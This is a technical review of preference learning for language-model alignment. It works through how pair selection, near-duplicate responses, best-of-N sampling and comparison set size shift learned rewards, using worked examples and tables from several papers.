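In their experiments, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted the models by maximum likelihood rather than with the estimator from the proof. Each model was given one person's ranking of four options and had to predict which of two other options that person would prefer. The table gives median accuracy for some of the tests, where guessing would score 50%.

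| Data | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on best-of-three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, zero means, random correlations | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Simulated, unequal means, random correlations | 63% | 68% | 71% |
| Simulated, unequal means, no correlations | 70% | 66% | 70% |
| Sushi, with every item ranked by every person | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Netflix films with the most ratings | 61% | 56% | 61% |

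The simulation results match the theorem's predictions. With zero means, the probit trained on pairs did no better than chance. It also found correlations in data that had none, and its results could depend on the starting values used in training. When the means differed, pairs carried some information about correlation, and the probit trained on them did better. In one such simulation, both it and the best-of-three version reached 95%.

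On real data, best-of-three training improved the probit's accuracy by one to five percentage points across the datasets and feature sets. The probit trained this way beat the logit by two points on the fully ranked sushi data and otherwise came within a point of it. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain over the logit to large differences in average popularity, which the logit already captures. The probit trained on pairs did worse than the logit on every real dataset, so a developer who switches to the probit but still collects only pairs may well lose accuracy.

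The correlations learned from best-of-three data look sensible, with 0.57 between the two *Kill Bill* films and −0.41 between *Memento* and *Pearl Harbor*. None of the datasets contained responses written by a language model. The tests closest to reward modeling used a language model's numerical representation of each film as input. In those tests, too, the best-of-three probit did about as well as the logit.

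### Anonymous and linked labels

The theorem applies to pairwise shares, which record how many people preferred each response but not which people. If the same labeller compares A with B, B with C and A with C, the answers together amount to a ranking of all three responses. In the simulation with zero means and random correlations, a model that used many ratings from each person also reached 67%.

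*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of preference learning, reports a similar result for populations with different types of annotator. Finite pairwise data cannot identify the mix of types; doing so requires rankings of at least three responses.

Anonymous labels also hide the reason for an even split between two responses, which *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines. The split may come from two groups with firm opposing preferences, or from people who are all indifferent and answer at random because the interface forces a choice. Asking the same people again can distinguish these cases, because people with firm preferences would repeat their answers, while indifferent people would do so only half the time.

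Developers who collect rankings already have some of the information that pairwise choices lack. For example, each InstructGPT ranking of nine responses contained rankings of 84 different sets of three. Splitting such rankings into pairs loses only precision if the Plackett-Luce model is right, but otherwise it discards the evidence that could reveal correlated tastes.

### Which uses depend on the missing information

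Predicting how often people will choose each response from a larger set requires knowing the correlations, as does personalising a model. In the example with zero means, a person who prefers A to B has a 67% chance of preferring C to B if the options are independent, but a 90% chance if A and C are near-clones.

Correlations also matter when a developer wants to offer varied responses. In the same example, adding B to A raises the average utility of each person's favourite by 0.56 standard deviations, while adding A's near-clone raises it by only 0.18. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested this by using each model to design a sushi menu. The logit's two-item menu was fatty tuna and tuna, which many of the same people like. The best-of-three probit's was tuna and sea urchin, a divisive item that appeals more to people who don't care for tuna. With menus of two or three items, the best-of-three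 probit's selections included more people's favourites.

Pairs are enough to rank responses by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, although near-duplicates among those alternatives can distort the average. Clone-robust estimation addresses this problem. Pairs can also identify a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a majority vote. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) identifies one in a simulation with two groups of people and three options, using only pairwise outcomes. The winner can also depend on who supplied the data. One group in the simulation had provided twice as many comparisons as the other, and pooling them all produced a different winner.

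## How the make-up of the training comparisons changes the reward

In that simulation, the winner changed because one group had supplied more of the comparisons. The choice of responses to compare can matter just as much, even if a developer collects only pairwise comparisons and has an unlimited supply of them.

It doesn't matter if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Any selection of pairs that links all the responses then leads to the same rewards, and a poor selection only makes the estimates noisier. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what happens otherwise. They showed that the Bradley-Terry loss equals

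$$L(r) = C + \sum_{\{A,B\}} q_{AB}\; D\big(p_{AB}\,\|\,\sigma(r_A - r_B)\big),$$

where C is a constant, $q_{AB}$ is the proportion of training comparisons that are between A and B, and $p_{AB}$ is how often A wins them. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probability is from the real one and is zero only if they match.

A reward function that matches every $p_{AB}$ makes every term zero, so the proportions $q_{AB}$ have no influence. If no reward function can match them all, training leaves errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and gives the most frequent pairs the most weight. In a test on artificial data with 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on average when the data followed the Bradley-Terry model and by 6.6 points when they didn't. Pukdee and colleagues attribute the difference to the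 form of the model, a limitation that more data can't fix.

### Attributes with diminishing value

Suppose a response's length adds the square root of that length to its value, so each extra unit of length adds less than the one before, while each unit of accuracy adds 1. A developer fits a linear reward, which has to give every unit of length the same weight.

If the responses in each training pair have lengths 0 and 1, their true difference in value is 1, so the fitted weight is 1 per unit. If the lengths are 0 and 4, the true difference is 2, spread over four units, so the fitted weight is 0.5. Each weight fits its own training pairs perfectly, but the two lead to opposite rankings of a new pair in which one response has 1 more unit of accuracy and the other has 1.5 more units of length.

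| Lengths in the training pairs | Weight on length | Value of 1.5 units of length | Predicted share choosing the more accurate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Half 0 and 1, half 0 and 4 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 54% |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 56% |

The equal mix gives a weight much closer to 0.5 than to 1, because changing the weight moves the prediction four times as much for the pairs four units apart as for the short ones. About three-quarters of the pairs would have to be short ones before the model predicted that most people choose the longer response.

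Each fitted weight is an average over the lengths that the training pairs happened to cover, so neither is right in general. Going from length 0 to 1.5 is really worth 1.22, more than the unit of accuracy, while going from 4 to 5.5 is worth only 0.35.

This resembles the range explanation of the attraction effect, in which a wider spread of quality scores makes each point seem less important. But the labellers' values in this example never change. So if the weight on length falls as the training pairs become more varied, a researcher can't tell from that alone whether the labellers have started to care less about length.

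*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a similar reversal. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains a language model on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. A response's implied reward depends on how much more likely training has made it. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the language model has a single adjustable parameter θ. Its probabilities for the responses are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so it can make the first response more likely than the third only by making the second, which is the best, the least likely.

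With ten comparisons of each pair, θ settled at −0.43 and the model produced the best response 48% of the time, though it produced the worst response more often than the middle one. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and five of each other pair, θ rose to 0.40 and the best response became the least likely, at 21%. The average true reward fell from 1.17 to about 0.9, which is worse than picking a response at random.

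Real reward models are large neural networks, which could learn a square root if the training pairs covered enough different lengths. This makes the problem less serious, but if the pairs only include lengths 0 and 1, the network's scores for longer responses would depend on how it extrapolates. Disagreement among labellers is harder to deal with, because a single reward function can't represent several people's conflicting preferences, however flexible it is.

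### Labellers who disagree

When labellers each follow the Bradley-Terry model but have different rewards, pooling their choices generally produces win rates that no single set of rewards can match. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that the standard method, trained on these pooled choices, ranks responses by their average win rate against all the others if every pair appears equally often. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count.

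A response's average win rate depends on its opponents, so the ranking depends on which responses are in the data. In one example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), two responses are equally common and a third is rare. Raising the third's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two DPO ranks higher. This happens even with infinite data covering every response. In another example, with groups of different political leanings, shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between options changes which one ranks first.

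*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the trained model delivers. Depending on how the developer samples the comparison pairs, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β or even have no upper limit. Here β sets how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. Nash learning, which looks for a model that no other model beats in pairwise comparisons, keeps the ratio near β/2 however the pairs are sampled. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much the choice of pairs matters for typical data.

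### Near-duplicates in the training data

Near-duplicates are an easy way for one kind of opponent to become too common. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapted a requirement from voting theory, where adding a copy of a candidate should not change who wins. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding a close enough copy of a response barely changes the rewards. Formally, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ > 0, there must be a distance ε > 0 such that adding a response within ε of an existing one

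- moves no existing response's reward by more than δ, and
- gives the copy a reward within δ of the original's.

The distance is between embeddings, numerical representations of the text. The definition applies only when the win rates in the data match those of the whole population. In a small dataset, comparisons with a copy contain new information, so the rewards should change.

If all labellers shared one reward function, copies would do little harm, because the true rewards would already fit every pair. Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard method fails when labellers differ, using an example with three responses (X, Y and Z) and three types of labeller. 40% of labellers rank the responses X, Y, Z, 30% rank them Z, X, Y, and 30% rank them Y, Z, X. Each labeller prefers a response to the next one in their ranking by odds of ten to one. The averages below count a response as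 winning half the time against itself.

| Response | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average win rate | Average after adding a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| Y | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| Z | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

Because Y usually beats Z and X usually loses to it, adding a copy of Z moves Y ahead of X, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

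The majorities in this example form a cycle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. But the reversal can happen without a cycle. Suppose 35% of people rank the responses X, Y, Z, 25% rank them X, Z, Y, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, and always choose accordingly. X beats each of the others 60% of the time, and Y beats Z 75% of the time. X has the highest average win rate, 57% to Y's 55%. After someone adds a copy of Z, Y leads 60% to 57.5%, even though most people still prefer X to every other response.

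### Giving copies less weight

Procaccia and colleagues' solution is to weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. Training then multiplies each pair's loss by the weights of both responses. A response and its copy split roughly the weight that the original had alone.

Procaccia and colleagues illustrate this method by placing responses at three corners of a square. The response at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. When they add a copy at (0.9, 1), the two have a combined weight of 0.42, and the weights of the other two responses fall from 0.375 to 0.34 and from 0.25 to 0.24. The fitted rewards follow the weighted average win rate, so in the examples above, Z and its copy would count as roughly one opponent and X would stay ahead. Procaccia and colleagues proved that this method is robust to approximate clones and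 that it matches the standard method if the responses are evenly spread out.

The proof assumes that each labeller's reward changes only gradually as the embedding changes. If an embedding places an answer close to its negation, the method will treat them as near-copies even though labellers would rate them very differently. Someone also has to decide what counts as "all possible responses", and equal volumes of an embedding space may not matter equally to people.

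In a case study, GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of labeller, who differed in how much they wanted to read about food, art and romance. Procaccia and colleagues trained neural networks on two datasets, one of which contained additional near-copies of the descriptions. With the standard method, romance had the highest average reward on the dataset without the additional copies, but art had the highest when they were included. With the weighted method, each topic's average reward was about the same on both datasets.

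This experiment used a single prompt and simulated labellers, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. It does suggest that the weighting can work outside the conditions of the proof. The proof assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in the experiment each description of Paris appeared in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses so that each group has enough comparisons.

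Even perfect weighting wouldn't recover the population's average reward, because the same pairwise share can come from a small lead that everyone agrees on or a larger average lead that people disagree about. Procaccia and colleagues proved that any method's error can be arbitrarily large for some populations.

### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, argue that the standard method works better in practice than these examples suggest, because usually only one person labels each pair. They assume that exactly one person labels each possible pair of responses, so each win rate is either 0 or 1. Under this assumption, they prove that a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward, and that if the labels are consistent with a ranking of all the responses, the reward model reproduces that ranking.

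This is because a response's average win rate is now the proportion of other responses it beats. A response that beats all the others has the highest possible rate, and adding copies of the losing responses can't displace it as long as it beats the copies too.

However, the "majority" in this result is just one person's label for each comparison. In the example without a cycle, X beats each of the others 60% of the time. If different people, chosen at random, label X's two comparisons, X wins both only 36% of the time. The theorem shows that the reward model respects the labels it was given, but those labels may not reflect what most people prefer.

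The theorem also assumes each response can have its own reward, independent of the others, but a neural network has to score similar responses similarly. If different people label many near-identical pairs, the network may well average their choices, which brings back the intermediate win rates that caused the problem.

Xiao and colleagues note that an earlier counterexample, by Noothigattu and colleagues, relied on some pairs having more comparisons than others. But Ge and colleagues found that linear reward functions can contradict the majority even when every pair has the same number of comparisons. When the labels for three responses form a cycle, the standard method gives all three the same reward, even though each label records a clear preference.

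For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing each pair's labels with the majority verdict before training. The rewards then rank responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is Copeland's rule in voting theory. In the example without a cycle, X stays first after the copy of Z is added, because X beats three opponents and Y beats two. But a 51% majority now counts as much as a 99% one, and training is still not robust to clones. In Procaccia and colleagues' original example, X, Y and Z have one majority win each, and adding the copy of Z gives Y a second win.

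### Pairs built from the best of N

Pairing the best of N responses with a worse one also changes the mix of comparisons, but the change is predictable, so one can calculate its effect on the reward.

Pukdee and colleagues proved a result that makes this easier. Suppose a developer draws the chosen response from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected response independently from another, $p_-$. How often A beats B, relative to how often B beats A, is then

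$$\frac{p_+(A)\,p_-(B)}{p_+(B)\,p_-(A)}.$$

This has exactly the Bradley-Terry form, with a reward of $\log(p_+/p_-)$ for each response. The reward reflects how much more often a response appears among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly reports that DPO makes a response more likely if it is more common among chosen responses than rejected ones, whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

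*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, by the same three researchers as the independence result, applies it to a judge who always picks the response with the highest true reward. Let p be the probability that the language model generates a particular response, and let F be that response's quantile, meaning the probability that a random response is no better. The derivation has three steps:

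1. The response is the best of N if none of the N is better and at least one is the response itself. Assuming no ties, the probability of this is $F^N - (F-p)^N$.
2. When p is small, this is approximately $N p F^{N-1}$.
3. If the rejected response is an independent draw from the same language model, its probability is p. Dividing by p and taking the logarithm gives a reward of

$$r = (N-1)\log F + \log N.$$

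The last term is the same for every response, so only the first term affects comparisons. For responses at quantiles 0.5 and 0.9, the difference in reward is $(N-1)\log 1.8$, which is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.11 when N is 8. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate group of N, the same steps give a reward of $(N-1)\log\frac{F}{1-F}$, and the differences are much larger.

| N | Gap with a random rejected response | Predicted wins for the better response | Gap with a worst-of-N rejected response | Predicted wins for the better response |
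|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59 | 64% | 2.20 | 90% |
| 4 | 1.76 | 85% | 6.59 | 99.9% |
| 8 | 4.11 | 98% | 15.38 | almost 100% |

A higher F always means a higher reward, so changing N never changes the order of the responses. But the size of the gap between two rewards is a poor measure of how strongly anyone prefers one response to the other, because it depends on N and on how many of the language model's responses fall between the two. If switching to a different language model moved the weaker response from quantile 0.5 to 0.3, the gap at N = 2 would grow from 0.59 to 1.10, although neither response had changed.

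If a longer response and a more accurate one are equally good, they also remain tied whatever N is. The weights therefore all grow by the same factor, and the trade-off between attributes stays the same. This growth can still matter in reinforcement learning, where larger rewards usually move a language model further from its starting point. The trade-off can change if the reward model is too simple to represent the new curve, as it did with the square root of length.

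### Why the usual methods have no exact target

Developers usually take both responses from the same group of N, pairing the best with either the worst or a random one of the rest. When two responses A and B are paired this way, the better one is always chosen, so its win rate against the other is 100%.

No finite difference in reward gives a probability of 100%, so training can always reduce the loss by widening the difference. How far it widens depends on the limits of the model and on which pairs are most common. This makes the practical methods harder to analyse than the version with independent draws.

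The two become more alike as N grows, because the best of a large group would rarely lose to an independent draw anyway. For reward functions with a bounded range, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* proves that the squared difference between the learned gaps shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N−1) when the rejected response is chosen at random, and exponentially when it is the worst in the group. These bounds are of little use for small groups, and the paper lists small N as an open problem.

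### Larger gaps but fewer kinds of comparison

Larger score gaps make a ranking easier to learn, because small errors in the scores are less likely to reverse it. But a larger N also makes the comparisons less varied. The best of two responses comes from the bottom half 25% of the time, compared with only 0.4% for the best of eight. With a large N, nearly every pair includes one of the very best responses, so the data provide little information about how to order the mediocre ones.

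The second factor, connectivity, measures how well the training pairs would reveal a difference between two reward functions that matters in the test. Connectivity is low if two reward functions agree on almost every training pair but disagree in the test. It can fall exponentially as N grows, while the gaps grow only in proportion to N.

Which effect is stronger depends on the number of training pairs. In simulations with independently drawn rejected responses, a larger N improved accuracy when there were few pairs. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it outperformed N = 8 by up to 10%.

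A test with real text supported only the first half of this pattern. It used prompts from UltraFeedback, responses from Llama 3.1 8B and an existing reward model in place of human judges. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many responses. Smaller groups caught up as the data grew, but never overtook the larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over all responses, so connectivity may have mattered less. A developer who pays for each label might therefore prefer a large N, while one with cheap automated labels might do better with more pairs from smaller groups.

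Pukdee and colleagues also measured both factors on four existing datasets. They trained a simple reward model on 10,000 pairs from each dataset and tested all four models on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Average gap in reward | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

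The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, despite having larger gaps than SHP. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and topics (the first two focus on safety), so these results can't isolate the effect of which responses were paired.

Changing the mix of responses while keeping the task fixed is a better test. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* does this with groups of four responses, making those from a chosen part of the quality range more or less common before pairing them. The theory predicts that accuracy improves when more responses fall between those the test compares. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the test is to tell harmful responses from acceptable ones, adding low-scoring responses helped most and adding high-scoring ones substantially reduced accuracy.

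The results for mathematics and general instructions are harder to interpret. On the mathematics problems, accuracy improved when the researchers removed some middling responses, although they advise including many nearly correct solutions for reasoning tasks. They explain that the language model was already so strong that its middling responses scored about as well as the correct answers in the test. This is plausible, but it means a developer would need to know a lot about both the responses and the test before using the theory to choose a mix.

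### When the judges don't agree

N is guaranteed not to change the order of the responses if all the judges share one latent reward and apply it without error. If the judges disagree, N can change the order even when the rejected response is an independent draw.

Suppose 60% of judges belong to one group and 40% to another, and a randomly chosen judge picks the best response from each set of N. Response A is at quantile 0.7 for both groups. Response B is at quantile 0.9 for the larger group and 0.1 for the smaller. Each response's frequency among the winners, relative to its frequency among all responses, is N times the average of $F^{N-1}$ over the judges, where $F$ is the response's quantile for a given judge.

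| N | A (liked fairly well by both groups) | B (divides the groups) | Predicted share preferring A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 55% |
| 8 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 22% |

The reward model learns to favour A when it is trained on pairs of responses, but B when it is trained on groups of eight. In a group of eight, a response is chosen only if someone ranks it near the top, and A rarely ranks that high.

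## Training experiments that change the number of responses compared

The switch from A to B between pairs and groups of eight came from a calculation. Xu and colleagues produced a similar reversal in a trained reward model, and their experiment is still the most direct evidence on how the number of responses in each comparison affects the learned reward. Their reversal has a different cause, which is that large sets put the responses most people like at a disadvantage because those responses split votes among themselves.

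### Two kinds of people and two kinds of response

Xu and colleagues start with a simple case in which there are two types of people and two kinds of response. Each type likes a different kind and places no value on the other. Their example is political commentary for conservatives and liberals. Someone who sees several responses of the kind they like picks one of them at random.

Let p be the share of people in the larger group, and ζ the probability that the language model produces a response of the kind this group likes. Each query contains K independently sampled responses, and the developer fits a multinomial logit with one reward for each kind. One would expect the majority's kind to get the higher reward, but this depends on K and ζ:

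1. If all the responses in a query are of one kind, the formula gives each a probability of 1/K whatever the rewards are. Only mixed queries carry any information.
2. In a mixed query, everyone can find something they like. A share p of people therefore choose a response of the majority's kind, however many of them there are.
3. If both kinds had the same reward, the multinomial logit would predict that this share equals the proportion of such responses in the query. Averaged over all mixed queries, the prediction is

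$$F = \frac{\zeta - \zeta^K}{1 - \zeta^K - (1-\zeta)^K}.$$

4. If p is below F, people choose the majority's kind less often than equal rewards predict, so training gives it the lower reward.

The denominator of F is the probability that a query is mixed. The numerator is the average proportion of the majority's kind over all queries, minus the contribution from queries that contain only that kind.

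The table applies this to Xu and colleagues' main example, where 60% of people are in the larger group and 80% of responses are the kind that group likes. The last column follows from minimising the multinomial loss with unlimited data.

| K | Threshold F | Reward of the majority's kind, minus the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | +0.41 |
| 3 | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 66% | −0.30 |
| 5 | 70% | −0.50 |

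With pairs, a mixed query always has one response of each kind, so the reward model scores the majority's preferred kind higher. With three responses, the 60% majority is exactly at the threshold, and the two kinds tie. With four or more, the reward model scores the minority's preferred kind higher.

This gets worse the more often the language model already produces what most people want. If it produced both kinds of response equally often, F would be 50% for every K and the majority would never lose. So in this model, a larger K does harm only when the mix is uneven. F also can't exceed (K−1)/K, because at least one response in a mixed query is of the minority's kind. With four responses, a majority of more than 75% therefore never loses.

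### From the reward to the language model

Xu and colleagues then simulated the rest of the process. With pairs and enough data, the language model almost always produced the majority's kind of response. With larger sets, it almost always produced the minority's kind, although it initially produced the majority's kind 80% of the time. They also proved that DPO fails under the same condition, because it leads to the same language model.

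The training setup partly explains the near-total switch. The objective multiplies the reward by the number of training examples, while the penalty for moving away from the original language model stays fixed. With enough data, even a tiny difference in reward therefore decides the outcome. Many developers instead keep the balance between reward and penalty constant. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the gap of 0.30 at K = 4 would only reduce the share of the majority's kind of response from 80% to 75%. With a coefficient of 0.1, the share would fall to 17%.

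Some methods can fail even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which is meant to reflect the range of people's preferences, uses the language model's own probability for a response as its reward. If 60% of people prefer one of two kinds of response, each response of that kind becomes 1.5 times as likely as each response of the other. With ten possible responses of each kind, the majority's choice makes up 60% of the output, as intended. But if the minority's choice can be written in a hundred ways and the majority's still in only ten, the majority's share falls to 13%. Xu and colleagues proved a similar result for another method, sequence likelihood calibration. They suggest that both methods would favour long responses, which can be worded in more ways than short ones, but they didn't test this on real text.

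### One question about Oppenheimer

For their experiment with real text, Xu and colleagues used a single prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave a short answer, and GPT-4 usually gave a longer one that also described who Oppenheimer was. They built two training sets of 800 queries each. Each query had one response from each model in the first set, and one GPT-3.5 response and three GPT-4 responses in the second.

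GPT-4 also acted as the annotators. It was instructed to look for a concise answer in 30% of choices and an informative one in the other 70%. It chose a GPT-4 response about 70% of the time in both datasets, so the two extra GPT-4 responses added almost no votes.

Xu and colleagues used the multinomial loss to train a reward model based on Google's PaLM 2 on each dataset, then tested both models on 1,000 new pairs. The model trained on pairs predicted the annotator's choice about 70% of the time. No pointwise scorer could do much better, since always favouring GPT-4 would also be right 70% of the time. The model trained on sets of four was right less than half the time, because it tended to score the GPT-3.5 response higher. If the models were responding to length or detail, the weight on that attribute had changed sign, even though the simulated annotators had the same preferences in both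 datasets.

The paper's explanation of this result contains a slip. In its example, an annotator picks the concise response from a pair 2/5 of the time, and the paper states that under IIA, adding two more informative responses would raise this to 2/3. It would actually lower it to 2/11, because each informative response would keep its odds of 3 to 2 against the concise one. The argument still works once this is corrected. Under IIA, the concise response should be chosen less often when more informative responses are added. If it isn't, the reward model can fit the data only by giving it a higher reward.

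The larger sets also had unequal numbers of responses from the two models, so the experiment changed both the size and the make-up of the sets. If each query had contained two responses from each model, the same annotators would have split 70 to 30 between the two pairs, and the multinomial loss would have given GPT-4 responses a lead of 0.85, the same as with one response from each. The experiment didn't include that comparison, so the result can't be attributed to the number of responses alone.

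The mix was also the least favourable possible for four responses. Every query had three responses of one kind and one of the other, which puts the threshold at its maximum of 75%, just above the annotators' 70% majority. If the language model had sampled the responses independently, about 88% of them would have had to be of the informative kind to overturn that majority.

Real labellers would probably care a little about which informative response they picked, which would weaken the effect. If their tastes for the four responses were independent, as the multinomial logit assumes, the concise response would win 12.5% of choices from the set of four. If they were indifferent between the three informative responses, it would win 30%. The reward reverses only when the concise response wins more than 25%, so for a reversal labellers would have to see the informative responses as nearly interchangeable.

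Xu and colleagues present results only for this prompt, though they report that others gave similar results. They also built the two types of annotator into the experiment. The experiment shows that a standard training method can reverse a clear majority preference, but how often this happens with ordinary preference data is still unknown.

### What the labels record

Xu and colleagues suggest that a developer could convert a choice among several responses into pairwise choices, which might be more robust. Whether this helps depends on how much the labeller has told the developer.

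The usual conversion, called rank breaking, treats a choice of one response as a win over each of the others. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Do not Repeat the Moves* (2024), a paper on choosing which products to offer, uses this method and explains the theory behind it. If people choose as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, the developer can estimate how often response i beats response j by counting only the times one of them was chosen, regardless of what else was in the set.

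The number of responses compared matters when the set contains near-copies. Suppose 100 labellers each see one concise response and three nearly identical informative ones, and 30 choose the concise response. Each of those 30 choices counts as three wins for the concise response, for a total of 90. Each of the other 70 choices counts as only one win over the concise response, because the chosen response's other two wins are over informative responses. The concise response therefore leads by 90 to 70, or 0.25 in log-odds. The multinomial loss gives the same lead.

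In a full ranking, the 70 labellers who want an informative answer would put all three informative responses above the concise one, which gives the informative responses 210 wins and 90 losses against it. They now lead by 0.85, which matches the 70% of people who prefer them. These labellers can rank the three informative responses in random order, because the wins and losses among those responses cancel out.

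| What the developer trains on | Lead of the informative responses | Predicted share preferring an informative response in a pair |
|---|---|---|
| The best response, with the multinomial loss | −0.25 | 44% |
| The best response paired with each of the others | −0.25 | 44% |
| The best response paired with one other at random | −0.25 | 44% |
| The best response paired with the worst | +0.85 | 70% |
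| Every pair from a full ranking | +0.85 | 70% |
| A full ranking, with the Plackett-Luce loss | +1.37 | 80% |

All six rows describe the same people looking at the same four responses. Asking only for the best response hides that most labellers also preferred the two unpicked informative responses to the remaining one. Turning the choice into pairs afterwards can't restore this information.

The bottom row is more surprising, because the Plackett-Luce loss uses the whole ranking and still overstates the majority. In this population, the concise response always comes either first or last. The Plackett-Luce model can't represent such a split with one reward per response, and its best fit understates the concise response's popularity. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), developers either apply this loss to rankings or break them into pairs. Zhu and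 colleagues found the Plackett-Luce loss more efficient when its assumptions hold, but in this example training on pairs is more accurate.

The InstructGPT team used every pair from each ranking, which would have prevented this particular reversal. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four responses and fitted the multinomial logit, which does not prevent it. Their options often included similar responses, but nobody knows whether the resulting reward favoured the response that differed from the others.

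Rankings take labellers more effort, and forcing an order on near-identical responses mostly adds noise. Allowing ties would help. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how Nakano and colleagues handled tied pairs by averaging the log-probabilities of the two possible outcomes, which pulls the rewards of the tied responses together. In the example, labellers could mark the three informative responses as equal without changing the lead of 0.85.

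### Adding a third colour

Pairwise comparisons also have a weakness, which *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* exposes by adding an option to the pool while still comparing two at a time. The paper trains copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. It generates 2,048 comparisons from an invented population in which 60% of people rank the colours blue, red, green, and 40% rank them red, green, blue.

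When the data contained only red and blue, RLHF produced a language model that almost always answered "blue". When the researchers included green, the model almost always answered "red", a switch that follows from the win rates.

| Colour | Against red | Against blue | Against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

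Adding green raises red's average win rate from 40% to 70%, while blue's stays at 60%. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these win rates gives red a reward about 0.3 higher than blue's, although 60% of people prefer blue to red.

This violates the economist Kenneth Arrow's voting-theory version of IIA, but the population's choice between red and blue satisfies Luce's version. Whether or not green is offered, 60% of people would choose blue and 40% red.

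A developer who asked these people for their favourite of the three colours would therefore have got the right answer, and the multinomial loss would score blue 0.41 above red. Here a choice among three corrects the wrong order that pairs give, whereas in Xu and colleagues' experiment larger sets reversed the right order that pairs gave. Neither format is safer in general, because choosing the best of a large set goes wrong when a popular response has many near-copies, and pooling pairs goes wrong when a weak response loses more often to one rival than to another.

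The researchers propose using a maximal lottery instead of ranking responses by a single reward. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible responses, chosen so that no other set would beat it on average in pairwise majority votes. It is the solution to a zero-sum game in which two players each pick a response and the payoff is the margin between the two responses. If one response beats all the others, it gets a probability of 1. Blue beats both red and green, so it is always chosen, whether or not green is present.

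The researchers trained a language model toward the maximal lottery with self-play preference optimisation, a method related to Nash learning. The model answered "blue" almost every time, both with two colours and with three. They also tested a population whose majorities form a cycle, so that each colour beats one of the others and loses to the third. The lottery-based model gave each colour about a third of the time. The RLHF model converged on green, although the cycle gives no basis for ranking green above the other two.

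One-word answers from an invented population differ greatly from real preference data, but they make the cause easy to see. Maximal lotteries also give only limited protection against extra options. Exact copies do not affect them, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that near-copies can, however close the copies are. For example, if A and B are exactly tied, any mixture of the two is a maximal lottery. Adding a rewording of A that is very slightly better than both would shift all the probability to the rewording. When the tied responses are very different, a trivial edit can therefore have a large effect on what the language model produces.

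### Training on rankings or on pairs

More recent experiments mostly test whether rankings lead to better results than pairs, which gives only indirect evidence about stability. The closest to a direct test of K is in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, where Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, compared snapshots of the arm's attempts by how much progress they showed, either choosing between two or ranking three, four or five at a time.

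The team trained reward models on the rankings, either with the Plackett-Luce loss or by splitting each ranking into all its pairs. They then trained the arm to maximise the learned reward. The table shows how often the arm succeeded, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Opening a drawer | Closing a door | Pressing a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% |
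| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% |
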